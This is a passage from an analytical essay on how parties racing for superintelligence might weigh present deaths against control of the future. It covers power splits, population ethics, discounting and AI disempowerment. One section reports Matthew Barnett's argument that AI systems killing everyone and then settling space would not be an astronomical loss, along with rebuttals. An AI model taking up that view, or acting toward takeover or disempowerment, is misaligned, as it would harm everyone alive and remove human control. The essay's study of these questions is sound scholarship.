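# Whether people weigh present deaths more than control of the long-run future

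## Deaths now, people later and control of the future

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Several governments and companies want it, and their choice is easiest to see with two great powers. Each power can race to get it first, accepting some risk of mass death from a war between the two or from an AI system that its builders cannot control. Alternatively, the two can agree in advance to a power split, in which each is guaranteed a share of the power and resources that superintelligence brings and neither tries to take the whole. Which option a party prefers depends partly on how it weighs the lives of people alive now against a say over what happens long after they die.

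So far the United States and China have discussed smaller steps. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A new dialogue between the two governments is to cover methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and his co-authors go further and propose a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (Axios, *First look*, 2026). A slowdown would not guarantee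 a split, though, because one side can still end up holding everything.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a numerical example of a split. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In the example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), defines this as enough technological advantage "to achieve complete world domination". The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Under a split, each would have 5,000.

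That example involves only resources. If the race also risks mass death, each party has to weigh resources against lives, and it isn't obvious how much in resources a life is worth.

### Four outcomes

Comparing present deaths with the long-run future involves three questions: how many of the people alive now die, whether later people exist at all, and who decides how those later people live. The answers can vary separately. A plague might kill half of humanity and leave descendants who recover and govern themselves. A government with an AI police force might take permanent power without killing anyone. If everyone alive chose to have no children, nobody would die early, but there would be no later people.

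Present deaths here means the deaths of people who are alive now, from any cause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Someone who cares only about present deaths therefore has reason both to want AI-driven medicine soon and to fear an AI catastrophe.

Four outcomes keep the three questions apart.

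| Outcome | People alive now | Later people | Who decides how they live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | The contest kills nobody | Exist | Our side together with others |
| Rule by others | The contest kills nobody | Exist | A rival or an AI system |
| Costly victory | Most die | Exist, descended from few survivors | Our side |
| Extinction | All die | None | Nobody |

Every racer hopes for a fifth outcome, in which nobody dies and their own side takes everything. It is not in the table because it involves no trade-off between lives and control.

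Someone who ranks the outcomes from best to worst in the order of the table would rather live under a rival than win if winning meant that most people died. Someone who reverses the two middle rows would rather win, even if most people died. That order alone does not show that she values control for its own sake, because she may expect the rival to rule so cruelly that later people would suffer more than the dead have lost.

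Other rankings are possible, and some are alarming. Someone who prefers costly victory to shared control would rather rule a depopulated world alone than share power, so a guaranteed share appeals to her only if she thinks she may lose the race. The view that extinction is better than rule by others is more plausible if the ruler is an AI system that would keep people in misery than if it is a foreign government that would rule about as well as one's own. Someone may also be indifferent between shared control and rule by others because she doesn't mind who decides as long as people live well.

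Comparing rule by others with costly victory is the most useful way to test how people weigh lives against control, since later people exist in both outcomes. Comparing costly victory with extinction gives a less clear test, because the two differ in the number of present deaths, in whether anyone comes later and in who has control. A strong preference for costly victory over extinction could come from any of these differences.

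### Extinction and disempowerment

Extinction is the death of every human being, with no successors. Disempowerment means that humans, or one group of them, survive but lose long-run control, which is the power to decide how resources and institutions are used long after the present generation has died. For humanity as a whole, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as a collective capacity "to set and reset goals" that determine people's future. Because this includes resetting goals, a society that chose its course once and can never change it has lost part of its control, even if it chose well.

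*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as humans losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic means of getting it back. This could happen even if humans stayed numerous and prosperous. Dependence on machines does not meet the definition, nor does a temporary handover of decisions. By the same test, a military occupation that ends after ten years is not disempowerment, however brutal it was. The loss can come gradually, through decisions that each look reasonable, and formal authority can outlast it. For example, a parliament might still meet and vote but no longer be able to change anything that matters.

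Much of the vocabulary in debates about AI covers both sides of this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives both the marginalisation and the extinction of humanity as hypothesised results of losing control of AI, and adds that the consequences would not necessarily be catastrophic. "Existential catastrophe" covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, of which extinction is only one form. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points to a further ambiguity, which is that an outcome with "no clear path to regaining control" could, read literally, include human extinction.

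If someone puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 10 per cent, we still don't know how many people they expect to die. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in comments on Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025) that existential risk is not the same as extinction risk, and that the difference might be a factor of two for a person who cares only about current lives. That factor is a guess, but the direction is right, because a takeover that spares everyone is far less bad by that person's values than one that kills everyone.

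Diplomatic language has a similar gap. At Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent's statement about military decisions is much the same. Both governments can agree to this without conceding anything to each other, because "human control" rules out control by an AI system but leaves open which humans are in charge. The phrase therefore offers no protection to an American who fears Chinese dominance or a Chinese citizen who fears American dominance.

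The phrase "with no successors" in the definition of extinction excludes a possible outcome in which AI systems kill everyone and then build a civilisation of their own. Everyone alive today would be dead, as in extinction, but later beings would exist, and the AI systems would decide how they live. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, wrote in the same discussion that his concern for distant generations does not particularly favour humans over AIs. For him, the main loss here would be the people alive today. Others would consider this outcome hardly different from an empty universe.

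### How to count the losses

Two people can rank the four outcomes in the same order and still disagree sharply about how much better or worse one is than another. Moral views about future people are one source of this disagreement.

On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. For example, if everyone freely chose to have no children and lived a full life, nobody would be worse off because there was no next generation. On the total view, adding a good life makes the world better, so the absence of future good lives is a loss. For example, the world would be better with an additional town of a thousand happy people who would otherwise never have lived.

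Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that costly victory kills 90 per cent of them. The move from rule by others to costly victory then costs 7.2 billion lives, and the further move to extinction costs another 0.8 billion. If present deaths are all that matters, the first move is nine times as bad as the second. On the total view the second move also removes everyone who would ever have lived afterwards, and it may be far the worse of the two. Yet both people may rank the outcomes identically. (The case for counting those missing people, and the case against, is a dispute of its own.)

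Neither the person-affecting view nor the total view settles how much control of the future is worth. People alive now may care a great deal about who governs their grandchildren, and someone who holds the person-affecting view can count that concern among those people's interests. Someone who holds the total view wants the future to contain many good lives, but may not mind who governs. Caring about the long run is therefore a different attitude from wanting one's own side to control it.

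Pure time preference means giving a benefit or a life less weight only because it comes later. At 3 per cent a year, a rate that Bostrom uses in one of his models, a life saved a century from now counts for about one-nineteenth of a life saved today. A life saved five centuries from now counts for about one 2.6-millionth. A person who discounts at a rate like that could fully accept the total view and still care almost entirely about the near future.

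Pure time preference is easy to confuse with ordinary caution about whether the future will arrive. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people are impatient because they may die and because humanity may die out, so it is better to consume early. Extinction risk makes people impatient in every scenario the paper considers, while having children can partly offset the effect of individual mortality. This impatience is not pure time preference, because a person who is impatient for these reasons doubts that anyone will be alive in the year 2500 but gives a life in that year full weight if there is one.

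The expected utility of a gamble is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 10 per cent chance of something worth 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of power or resources is worth less to its holder than the one before, as a second house is usually worth less to a family than the first.

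In Forethought's example, whether a power should prefer the split to the race depends on how it values additional units. If every unit is worth the same, the race is worth half of 10,000 plus half of 1, or 5,000.5 units. That is slightly more than the sure 5,000, so a power has no reason to prefer the split. If each tenfold increase is worth the same amount, which is a strong form of diminishing returns, 1 unit scores 0, 100 units score 2 and 10,000 units score 4. The race then scores 2 on average, so it is worth no more than a guaranteed 100 units, and the split offers fifty times that. Forethought assumes returns of this kind for both powers. A government whose ambitions grow in step with its resources would not find the example persuasive, at least while it leaves out the deaths.

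Including deaths takes one more number, w. Suppose a party values having no control at 0, full control at 1 and everyone's death at −w. The weight on deaths, w, is then how bad the party finds everyone's death, as a multiple of what it would gain by going from no control to full control. A party with w = 9 that would otherwise be certain to lose control would gamble on full control as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as having no control. The weight is negative for a party that would rather everyone died than live under others.

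This number is convenient but crude. It combines the deaths of present people with the absence of later people, so two parties may have the same value of w for different reasons.

### What people ought to weigh, what they say and what they do

Moral arguments concern how people ought to rank the outcomes, while surveys record what people say about those outcomes. Spending, voting and racing are behaviors, and inferring a ranking directly from any of them is risky.

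One reason is that action depends on beliefs as well as values. Grace wrote that the stakes of AI put most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from not being dead. Adam Kaufman, a commenter, objected that people who agree about the dangers can still act differently: some would happily take a 50 per cent chance of death for a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence that does what people want, while others would refuse a 10 per cent risk of extinction for a 90 per cent chance of utopia. Another commenter replied that those who race mostly do disagree about the facts, such as how bad the world would be if another country got there first. Both could be right about different people, and we can't tell from a government's decision to race which explanation applies.

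The decision to race may also simply be a mistake. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. If so, a racer may be acting against its own priorities.

In the comments on the earlier essay, Barnett nonetheless treats behavior as the better guide to what people value. Societies spend heavily on healthcare and very little on explicit efforts to prevent existential catastrophe. Governments run up debt, and birth rates have fallen. He infers that people care mostly about those now alive. Greenblatt replies that the same method would show that people hardly mind dying of old age, since societies spend even less on preventing that. This is a good reply, because low spending on a danger may equally reflect indifference, ignorance of the danger, or a belief that money would not help.

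Official statements and actions are no easier to interpret. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". A government would behave this way if it wanted sole control, but also if it most wanted shared control and feared ending up under the other country's rule.

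## Whether losing future people makes extinction worse than the deaths it causes

Philosophers who ask how bad extinction would be often start from a comparison in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, a guess that psychologists have since tested. He himself believed that the difference between the 99 per cent war and extinction is "very much greater".

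If 8 billion people are alive, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion of them and extinction kills only 80 million more, so Parfit's view must rest on what would have come afterwards. He pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

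He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would object to losing nearly all the happiness there could ever have been. The other group sees little value in the sum, but cares about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and thinks the highest achievements in these are still to come. So someone can reject the total view and still accept the ranking. She might think that a second happy planet adds nothing to the first, but still care a great deal that extinction would prevent anyone from completing physics.

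During the Cold War, people asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communist rule or to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this question left out what a nuclear war would do to future generations. The same objection applies to any comparison of rule by others with extinction that considers only people now alive.

### How large the loss could be

The utilitarian version of the argument has three premises: a good life that nobody gets to live is a loss, extinction could prevent an enormous number of such lives, and a life does not matter less because it comes later. Someone who accepts all three should conclude that the loss of future people is most of what makes extinction bad. To draw a conclusion about what to do, they must also believe that people today can change the chance of extinction.

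Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many future lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

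Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first, even though these seem like reasons to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He reckoned that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years. This conclusion requires only that the future could last vastly longer than any delay, so the star counts hardly matter.

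*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends the view that effects on the far future, roughly anything more than a century away, are the most important feature of what we do today. Its lowest estimate of future lives, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, is 100 trillion. This assumes 10 billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, in line with how long other mammal species last. If a policy lowered the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, the expected gain would be a million lives (100 trillion divided by 100 million).

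They also estimate what $100 would buy. Bednets against malaria save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. The table gives their figures for three ways of reducing the risk of extinction or something equally bad.

| Lives gained per $100 | If 100 trillion future lives are expected | If 10¹⁸ are expected | If 10²⁴ are expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
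| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making superintelligence safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On a cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, only work on superintelligence does better than bednets, and its estimated benefit has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence, so at this population estimate their case depends on a judgement about AI.

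For a government deciding whether to race, cost per life saved is less important. The race may change the risk of extinction by far more than a millionth of a percentage point, and the government needs to know how much worse extinction would be than 8 billion deaths.

### Whether missing people are a loss

On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad only for those who live through it or die in it. Bostrom applied this view to his own argument. He estimated that sudden extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each of the 6 billion people then alive, a loss on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. If new technology might let some people now alive live for an extremely long time, delaying it would also harm those who die before it arrives. Bostrom developed this point at length in 2026.

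Someone who places no value on future generations still has reason to be very cautious about extinction. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined physicists' assurances that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. One team had calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million. With 6 billion people alive, that limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent worked out that, even ignoring later generations, the risk would have to be no higher than about one in a quadrillion a year to be consistent with ordinary policy on radiation hazards.

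The standard objection to the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem. Who gets born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, and large policies change both. Suppose a government picks a cheap, risky energy policy, and two centuries later a leak of nuclear waste kills thousands of people. Under the safer policy, different people would have been born, and these victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living until the leak, the risky policy was not worse for them. The person-affecting view then implies that the policy made nothing worse, because it was worse for no one. In a talk, Parfit called such implications clearly false. He held that these effects are just as bad as they would be if they were worse for someone, which he named the No-Difference view. In his book, he proposed concealing the problem from those who decide on nuclear energy, because they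 would choose better if they wrongly believed that the risky policy was against the victims' interests.

Greaves and MacAskill use climate change to make the same objection. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If that removed the reason to protect them, governments would have very little reason to act.

This is a strong objection, but it doesn't establish that extinction is worse than the deaths it causes. In the energy and climate cases somebody will exist either way, and the objection shows that we should care how well their lives go, whoever they turn out to be. We could accept that and still not care whether anybody exists. Some philosophers hold a "wide" person-affecting view, which matches people in the smaller population with people in the larger one and compares them pair by pair. Someone who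 holds this view can condemn the risky energy policy and still think extinction is no loss beyond the harm to present people, because the later people in the surviving world have no counterparts.

Another common view is the Asymmetry, which Thomas defines in *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term* as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but have no duty to create good ones. Taken alone, this can make extinction look attractive, because extinction would prevent every future bad life, and nobody had a duty to create the good lives it would also prevent. A defender of the Asymmetry has to explain why good lives can make up for bad ones if we have no duty to create them.

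The total view also has an awkward implication. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, compares a world of ten billion people who have lives of very high quality with a world of vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living. If we add up whatever makes life worth living, the second world is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid it and also solve the non-identity problem, but admitted that he had not found one. He makes his claim about extinction a few pages later.

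However, someone can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still give missing lives some value, in which case the number of those lives matters. For example, they might think that each additional life adds less value when many people already exist, but regard a future without people as an enormous loss.

### Whether later lives count for less

Many philosophers reject pure time preference, and a case from Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* helps explain why. A lazy technician doesn't check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. The same people would have been born whether or not he checked, so the non-identity problem does not arise. The leak is plainly bad for them, and it is hard to see why the delay should count in the technician's favour.

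Greaves and MacAskill say that almost all moral philosophers oppose pure time preference, and they list Frank Ramsey (1928) and Tyler Cowen (1992) among its opponents. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

The discount rate makes a large difference to Parfit's comparison. Suppose that humanity would otherwise continue indefinitely with 10 billion lives a century, or 100 million a year. At 3 per cent a year, those lives count for about 3.3 billion present lives (100 million divided by 0.03). The 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion, so the step from peace to that war is worse than the step from that war to extinction. This holds for any discount rate above about 1.3 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the same future counts for 100 billion present lives, and the step to extinction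 is much worse, as Parfit claimed. Bostrom could therefore say that his conclusion survives some discounting, while Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument fails at even a modest rate.

There are some reasons to discount future lives. Bostrom doubts that utilitarians can avoid discounting altogether, because our actions might affect infinitely many people, and we may not be able to tell which action is better by adding up infinitely many lives. Another reason is that if every future life counts in full, the present generation may have to give up nearly everything. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, society today is far from it. A limit on what we owe to later people also would not make their deaths less bad.

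A more promising defence appeals to relationships rather than dates. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, and perhaps a generation may favour itself and its children over remote descendants. Mogensen, in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ?'*, calls this discounting for kinship (δ is the rate of pure time preference). He answers Parfit's objections to it but finds that it has several limitations. Greaves and MacAskill mention similar work by Kieran Setiya and doubt that such partiality could be strong enough to defeat their argument. Their lowest estimate is 12,500 future people for each person now alive, so each person now alive would have to count as much as 12,500 later people for the two groups to weigh the same.

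Special obligations may still limit what a government should do, however bad extinction is. A government owes its citizens protection that it may not owe to people in the year 5000. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such obligations can be outweighed when enough is at stake, as in wartime, when people may have to leave their families and risk their lives. They do not extend this argument to atrocities. They write that some prohibitions may be close to absolute, and that there is almost always a less brutal way to achieve a similar long-run good. On their account, a government could not easily use the long-run future to justify a victory that kills most people alive.

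### How long humanity would last anyway

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but still thinks the usual estimates of the future's value are too large. The simplest model in his *High risk, low reward* gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of these centuries is v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth 999 centuries if r is 0.1 per cent, but four if r is 20 per cent, which is close to what many longtermists estimate for this century.

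At 10 billion lives a century, four centuries contain 40 billion lives, not 100 trillion. Whether Parfit's ranking holds then depends on how quickly the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover. If they recovered at once, the war would mean the loss of 7.92 billion lives, and extinction would mean the loss of about 40 billion more, roughly five times as many. But recovery would be slow, and the total view also counts the people who are never born because of it as losses from the war. If the survivors and their descendants average only 5 billion lives a century, the war loses about 28 billion lives compared with peace, which is more than the further 20 billion or so lost if extinction happens instead. Partiality also matters with so short a future, since giving a living person the weight of five later ones is enough to make the 8 billion count as much as the 40 billion.

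The model also limits the benefit of reducing the risk now. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving it rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which covers this century and everything expected after it, so the gain is f × v. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century's value, because the risk returns in the next. Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are worth more. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time that has passed, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of the time, the same cut is worth four and a half times as much as the present century.

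The best reply is that the risk may fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a time of perils, in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit that power. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in each of the next two centuries and 0.1 per cent in every century after that. By Thorstad's formula, the expected future is then worth about 641 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20 per cent. Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported, but even a one-in-ten chance that it is true, with a constant 20 per cent risk otherwise, makes the expected future worth about 68 centuries.

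This reasoning, taken far enough, implies that a tiny chance of an immense future outweighs everything else. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. This problem does not arise for a one-in-ten chance that humanity reaches safety, because that chance is not tiny.

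Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also warns that small reductions in risk can be larger than they sound. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom valued a one-in-100-million reduction in existential risk at 100 million lives, assuming humanity could last another billion years on Earth. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century has to stay below about two in a million. The present generation can't keep the risk that low for its remote descendants.

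The effects of most present actions may well fade within a few centuries. But we can be confident that extinction would last because, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, there is almost no chance that humans would evolve again. This is true even if we have little idea how long humanity would otherwise have survived.

### What present people lose if nobody follows them

Someone who gives future people no weight may still think extinction is worse than the deaths it causes. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people's projects depend on others living after them, which is what he means by "afterlife". *High risk, low reward* cites the book in connection with the end of all nations, cultures and families.

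If a researcher working on a cure that will take sixty years learned that humanity would die out shortly after her own death, her work would lose most of its point, even though her life would be no shorter. She is alive now, so the person-affecting view can count this loss. The loss can increase w, the weight on everyone's death, even for a party that doesn't care about later people for their own sake.

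The argument is most convincing for an extinction that people see coming. If everyone died tonight without warning, nobody would spend years thinking their work was pointless, although we could still say that their projects had failed. The loss is also limited, because only 8 billion people have projects that could fail in this way, and most of those projects need successors for only a century or two. It is hard to believe that this loss makes extinction thousands of times worse than the deaths it causes, as 100 trillion missing lives might.

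Scheffler's argument also gives only some people a reason to care who is in charge. The researcher's cure would be as useful under a foreign government as under her own. But if someone has spent her life building a free press, rule by others could destroy her project, as extinction could.

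## Whether it matters who controls the long-run future

Someone may want there to be people in the year 3000 without minding whether an American, Chinese or AI government rules them. The risk of extinction someone should accept to change who governs depends on how much worse she expects the other government to be. Suppose she scores a future run by her own side at 100 and extinction at 0. If she scores a rival's rule at 90, she should risk extinction to put her own side in control only if the risk is below 10 per cent, because a 90 per cent chance of 100 is worth 90. If she scores the rival's rule at 10, she can accept any risk below 90 per cent. Her weight on deaths, w, is 9 in the first case and about 0.11 in the second, although she scores extinction at 0 in both.

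### Reasons for wanting control

One reason to want control is that you expect your own values to produce much better lives. An American might think that permanent censorship would make billions of people worse off. This is a prediction, so evidence could change it, and it gives her no reason to resist a rival who would govern as she would.

Self-government is a different reason to care who has control, because people may want to make their own decisions even if a foreign ruler would make better ones. MacAskill (2025) leaves open in *Better Futures* whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process as well as have good results. If it must, even a benevolent takeover would make the future less good. But self-government is a reason to want control of your own country, and ruling other countries would deny them self-government.

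Some people are loyal to a nation or species and want its members to shape the future even if others would do it better. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes the "humanity forever" view that a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about, even if it contained much moral reflection and nothing offensive to us. It contrasts this with the "worthy successor" idea that a great future has to be radically different from humanity today. Loyalty to the species is a reason to fear rule by AI systems, but not a reason for an American to fear Chinese rule.

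A government may also want control because it distrusts its rival. It might be happy with half the world's resources if it believed the other side would keep to its half. Credible guarantees would remove this reason, but they would do little to reassure someone who thinks the rival's values are terrible.

Finally, some people want power. George Adams, a commenter on Grace's essay, wrote that many people, typically men, will risk death for higher status, and that the creators of AGI will keep gaining status until the point of ruin. His evidence is mostly wartime behavior, and loyalty to a nation explains one of his examples, Japan's kamikaze pilots, at least as well. An equal share can't satisfy someone who wants to be above everyone else, but they will probably give one of the other reasons in public.

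### If AI systems replaced everyone

Bostrom's argument for putting safety first assumes that extinction would leave the universe without the lives it could have contained. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, accepts this for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone could go on to settle space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. He thinks it would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but he does not think it would be an astronomical loss, because vast numbers of later lives would still exist. He would still accept a one-year delay in AI if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

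The argument requires that AI lives count morally. Barnett is a preference utilitarian, so he judges outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of those in them. In the discussion of Grace's essay, he wrote that an AI system's preferences could look bizarre or meaningless to us and still matter, if the system is a complex agent that plans for the long term.

Other people think that only conscious beings matter. Barnett's earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, gives some reasons to expect that AIs will be conscious. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both, it may not be rare. An AI system with an odd goal might also get satisfaction from achieving it, as a person does from buying a luxury watch.

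None of this shows that the AIs would be conscious. Dylan Richardson, a commenter on Barnett's 2026 essay, thought AI minds might be much stranger than Barnett supposes, perhaps with only brief bursts of experience that end with each task. Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that an engineered pandemic could kill everyone before AI systems could look after themselves. The power plants would then fail, and there would be no AIs either. A war between two states racing for superintelligence might have the same result, so Barnett's argument doesn't apply to every way a race could end in extinction.

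Even if AI lives count fully, a future run by AIs is unlikely to be exactly as good as one run by humans. A commenter, Denkenberger, argued that the choice between them matters unless the two futures differ in value by less than one part in a billion. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover now would probably only delay it, so humans would gain a period of control that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger answered that this argument holds only if humans are certain to lose control eventually.

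The arithmetic supports Denkenberger. Barnett cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain far more than 10²³ lives. If preventing a takeover has a 1 per cent chance of securing human control for good, and a human future would be 1 per cent better than an AI one, prevention is worth as much as 10¹⁹ lives. This figure is far smaller if the risk of extinction stays high in every century, as in Thorstad's simplest model. The calculation also assumes that a human future would be better than an AI one. Denkenberger said that most people think so, but Vasco Grilo replied that dinosaurs might have said the same about their own extinction.

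Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict such effects. Experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, so he thinks claims about billions of years are not credible. Charlie Guthmann replied that some broad outcomes are easier to predict than details. Someone told five million years ago that humans were coming could not have foreseen much about chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would become dominant and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. Similarly, we might be able to predict who will be in control but not what they will do with it. But we need to know what they will do before we can say whose control would be better.

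### How much could depend on the controller

Greenblatt, replying to Barnett in the discussion of Grace's essay, argues from Barnett's own moral view. He agrees that if all preferences count, a universe run by an AI that wants only paperclips could have some value. But he thinks that on any plausible version of this view, worlds could differ in value by many orders of magnitude. The AI might create huge numbers of worker AIs whose preferences go unsatisfied, or it might do nearly all the work with machines too simple to have preferences. A preference utilitarian should therefore care a great deal about which AI system, or which people, take control.

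This doesn't yet favour humans over AIs. In comments from 2024, Greenblatt said that he expects thoughtful humans who reflect for long enough to converge substantially on values like his. He expects less convergence from AIs, because training may leave them with complicated values that omit things he cares about. He guessed that even if two parties both try to create good experiences, they may disagree so much about which are best that one would value the other's use of a computer at a hundredth of its own. He did not explain his reasons in detail, so this is better read as an estimate than as an argument.

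They also disagree about where value would come from. Barnett expects that AIs aligned with human preferences would mostly serve the ordinary consumption of existing people. Conscious minds would then be a by-product of economic activity, whether humans or AIs were in charge, and he sees no clear reason to expect more of them under human control. Greenblatt expects nearly all the value to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it. He thinks selfishness reduces the value of human-controlled and AI-controlled futures about equally, so the comparison depends on what the altruistic minority in each would do.

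If Greenblatt is right about human convergence, an American should consider Chinese control much less bad than control by an AI system with alien values, and a Chinese citizen should think the same about American control. This is less reassuring if the winner is a small group that never reflects, or that stops everyone else from reflecting.

### Surviving and flourishing

Humans could keep control of the future and still use it badly. MacAskill distinguishes two ways to improve the future. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill argues that working on flourishing is a priority comparable to working on survival.

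In his main example, the chance of surviving is 80 per cent and the future after that is 10 per cent as good as it could be. The expected value is therefore 8 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 percentage points. If S is the chance of surviving and F is the value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best feasible value, the second gain divided by the first is S(1 − F)/(F(1 − S)).

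| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if we survive | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

These ratios compare complete solutions to both problems, which nobody has. MacAskill says flourishing is probably harder to improve, and regards this as the strongest objection to his view. But small improvements could still matter a lot. In the first row, raising the value of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

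MacAskill also suggests that a world that only just avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways. Its future would then be worth less than average, so saving it would be less valuable than it first appears.

In his framework, a takeover by misaligned AIs counts as a failure to survive and has roughly zero value. Barnett would dispute this. If AIs ran the future about as well as humans would, their takeover would kill or disempower people now alive but leave the long-run value much the same.

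The low figure for flourishing is also open to dispute. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define a eutopia as a future at least 90 per cent as good as the best feasible one, and argue that it is a narrow target. They accept the implication that a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than being guaranteed any one of many futures that seem wonderful to us. By their definition, the gamble is worth at least 54 per cent of the best feasible future, while a future that seems wonderful might be worth only 10 per cent.

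A government that was sure its own rule would lead to eutopia could use the argument of *Better Futures* to defend a race with a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone. But MacAskill doesn't claim that people should maximise the good by any means, and he says special obligations to people alive now generally favour survival. He also thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, so committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. *Better Futures* therefore supports caring how the future goes much more strongly than it supports wanting your own side to control it alone.

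### Moral uncertainty and several centres of power

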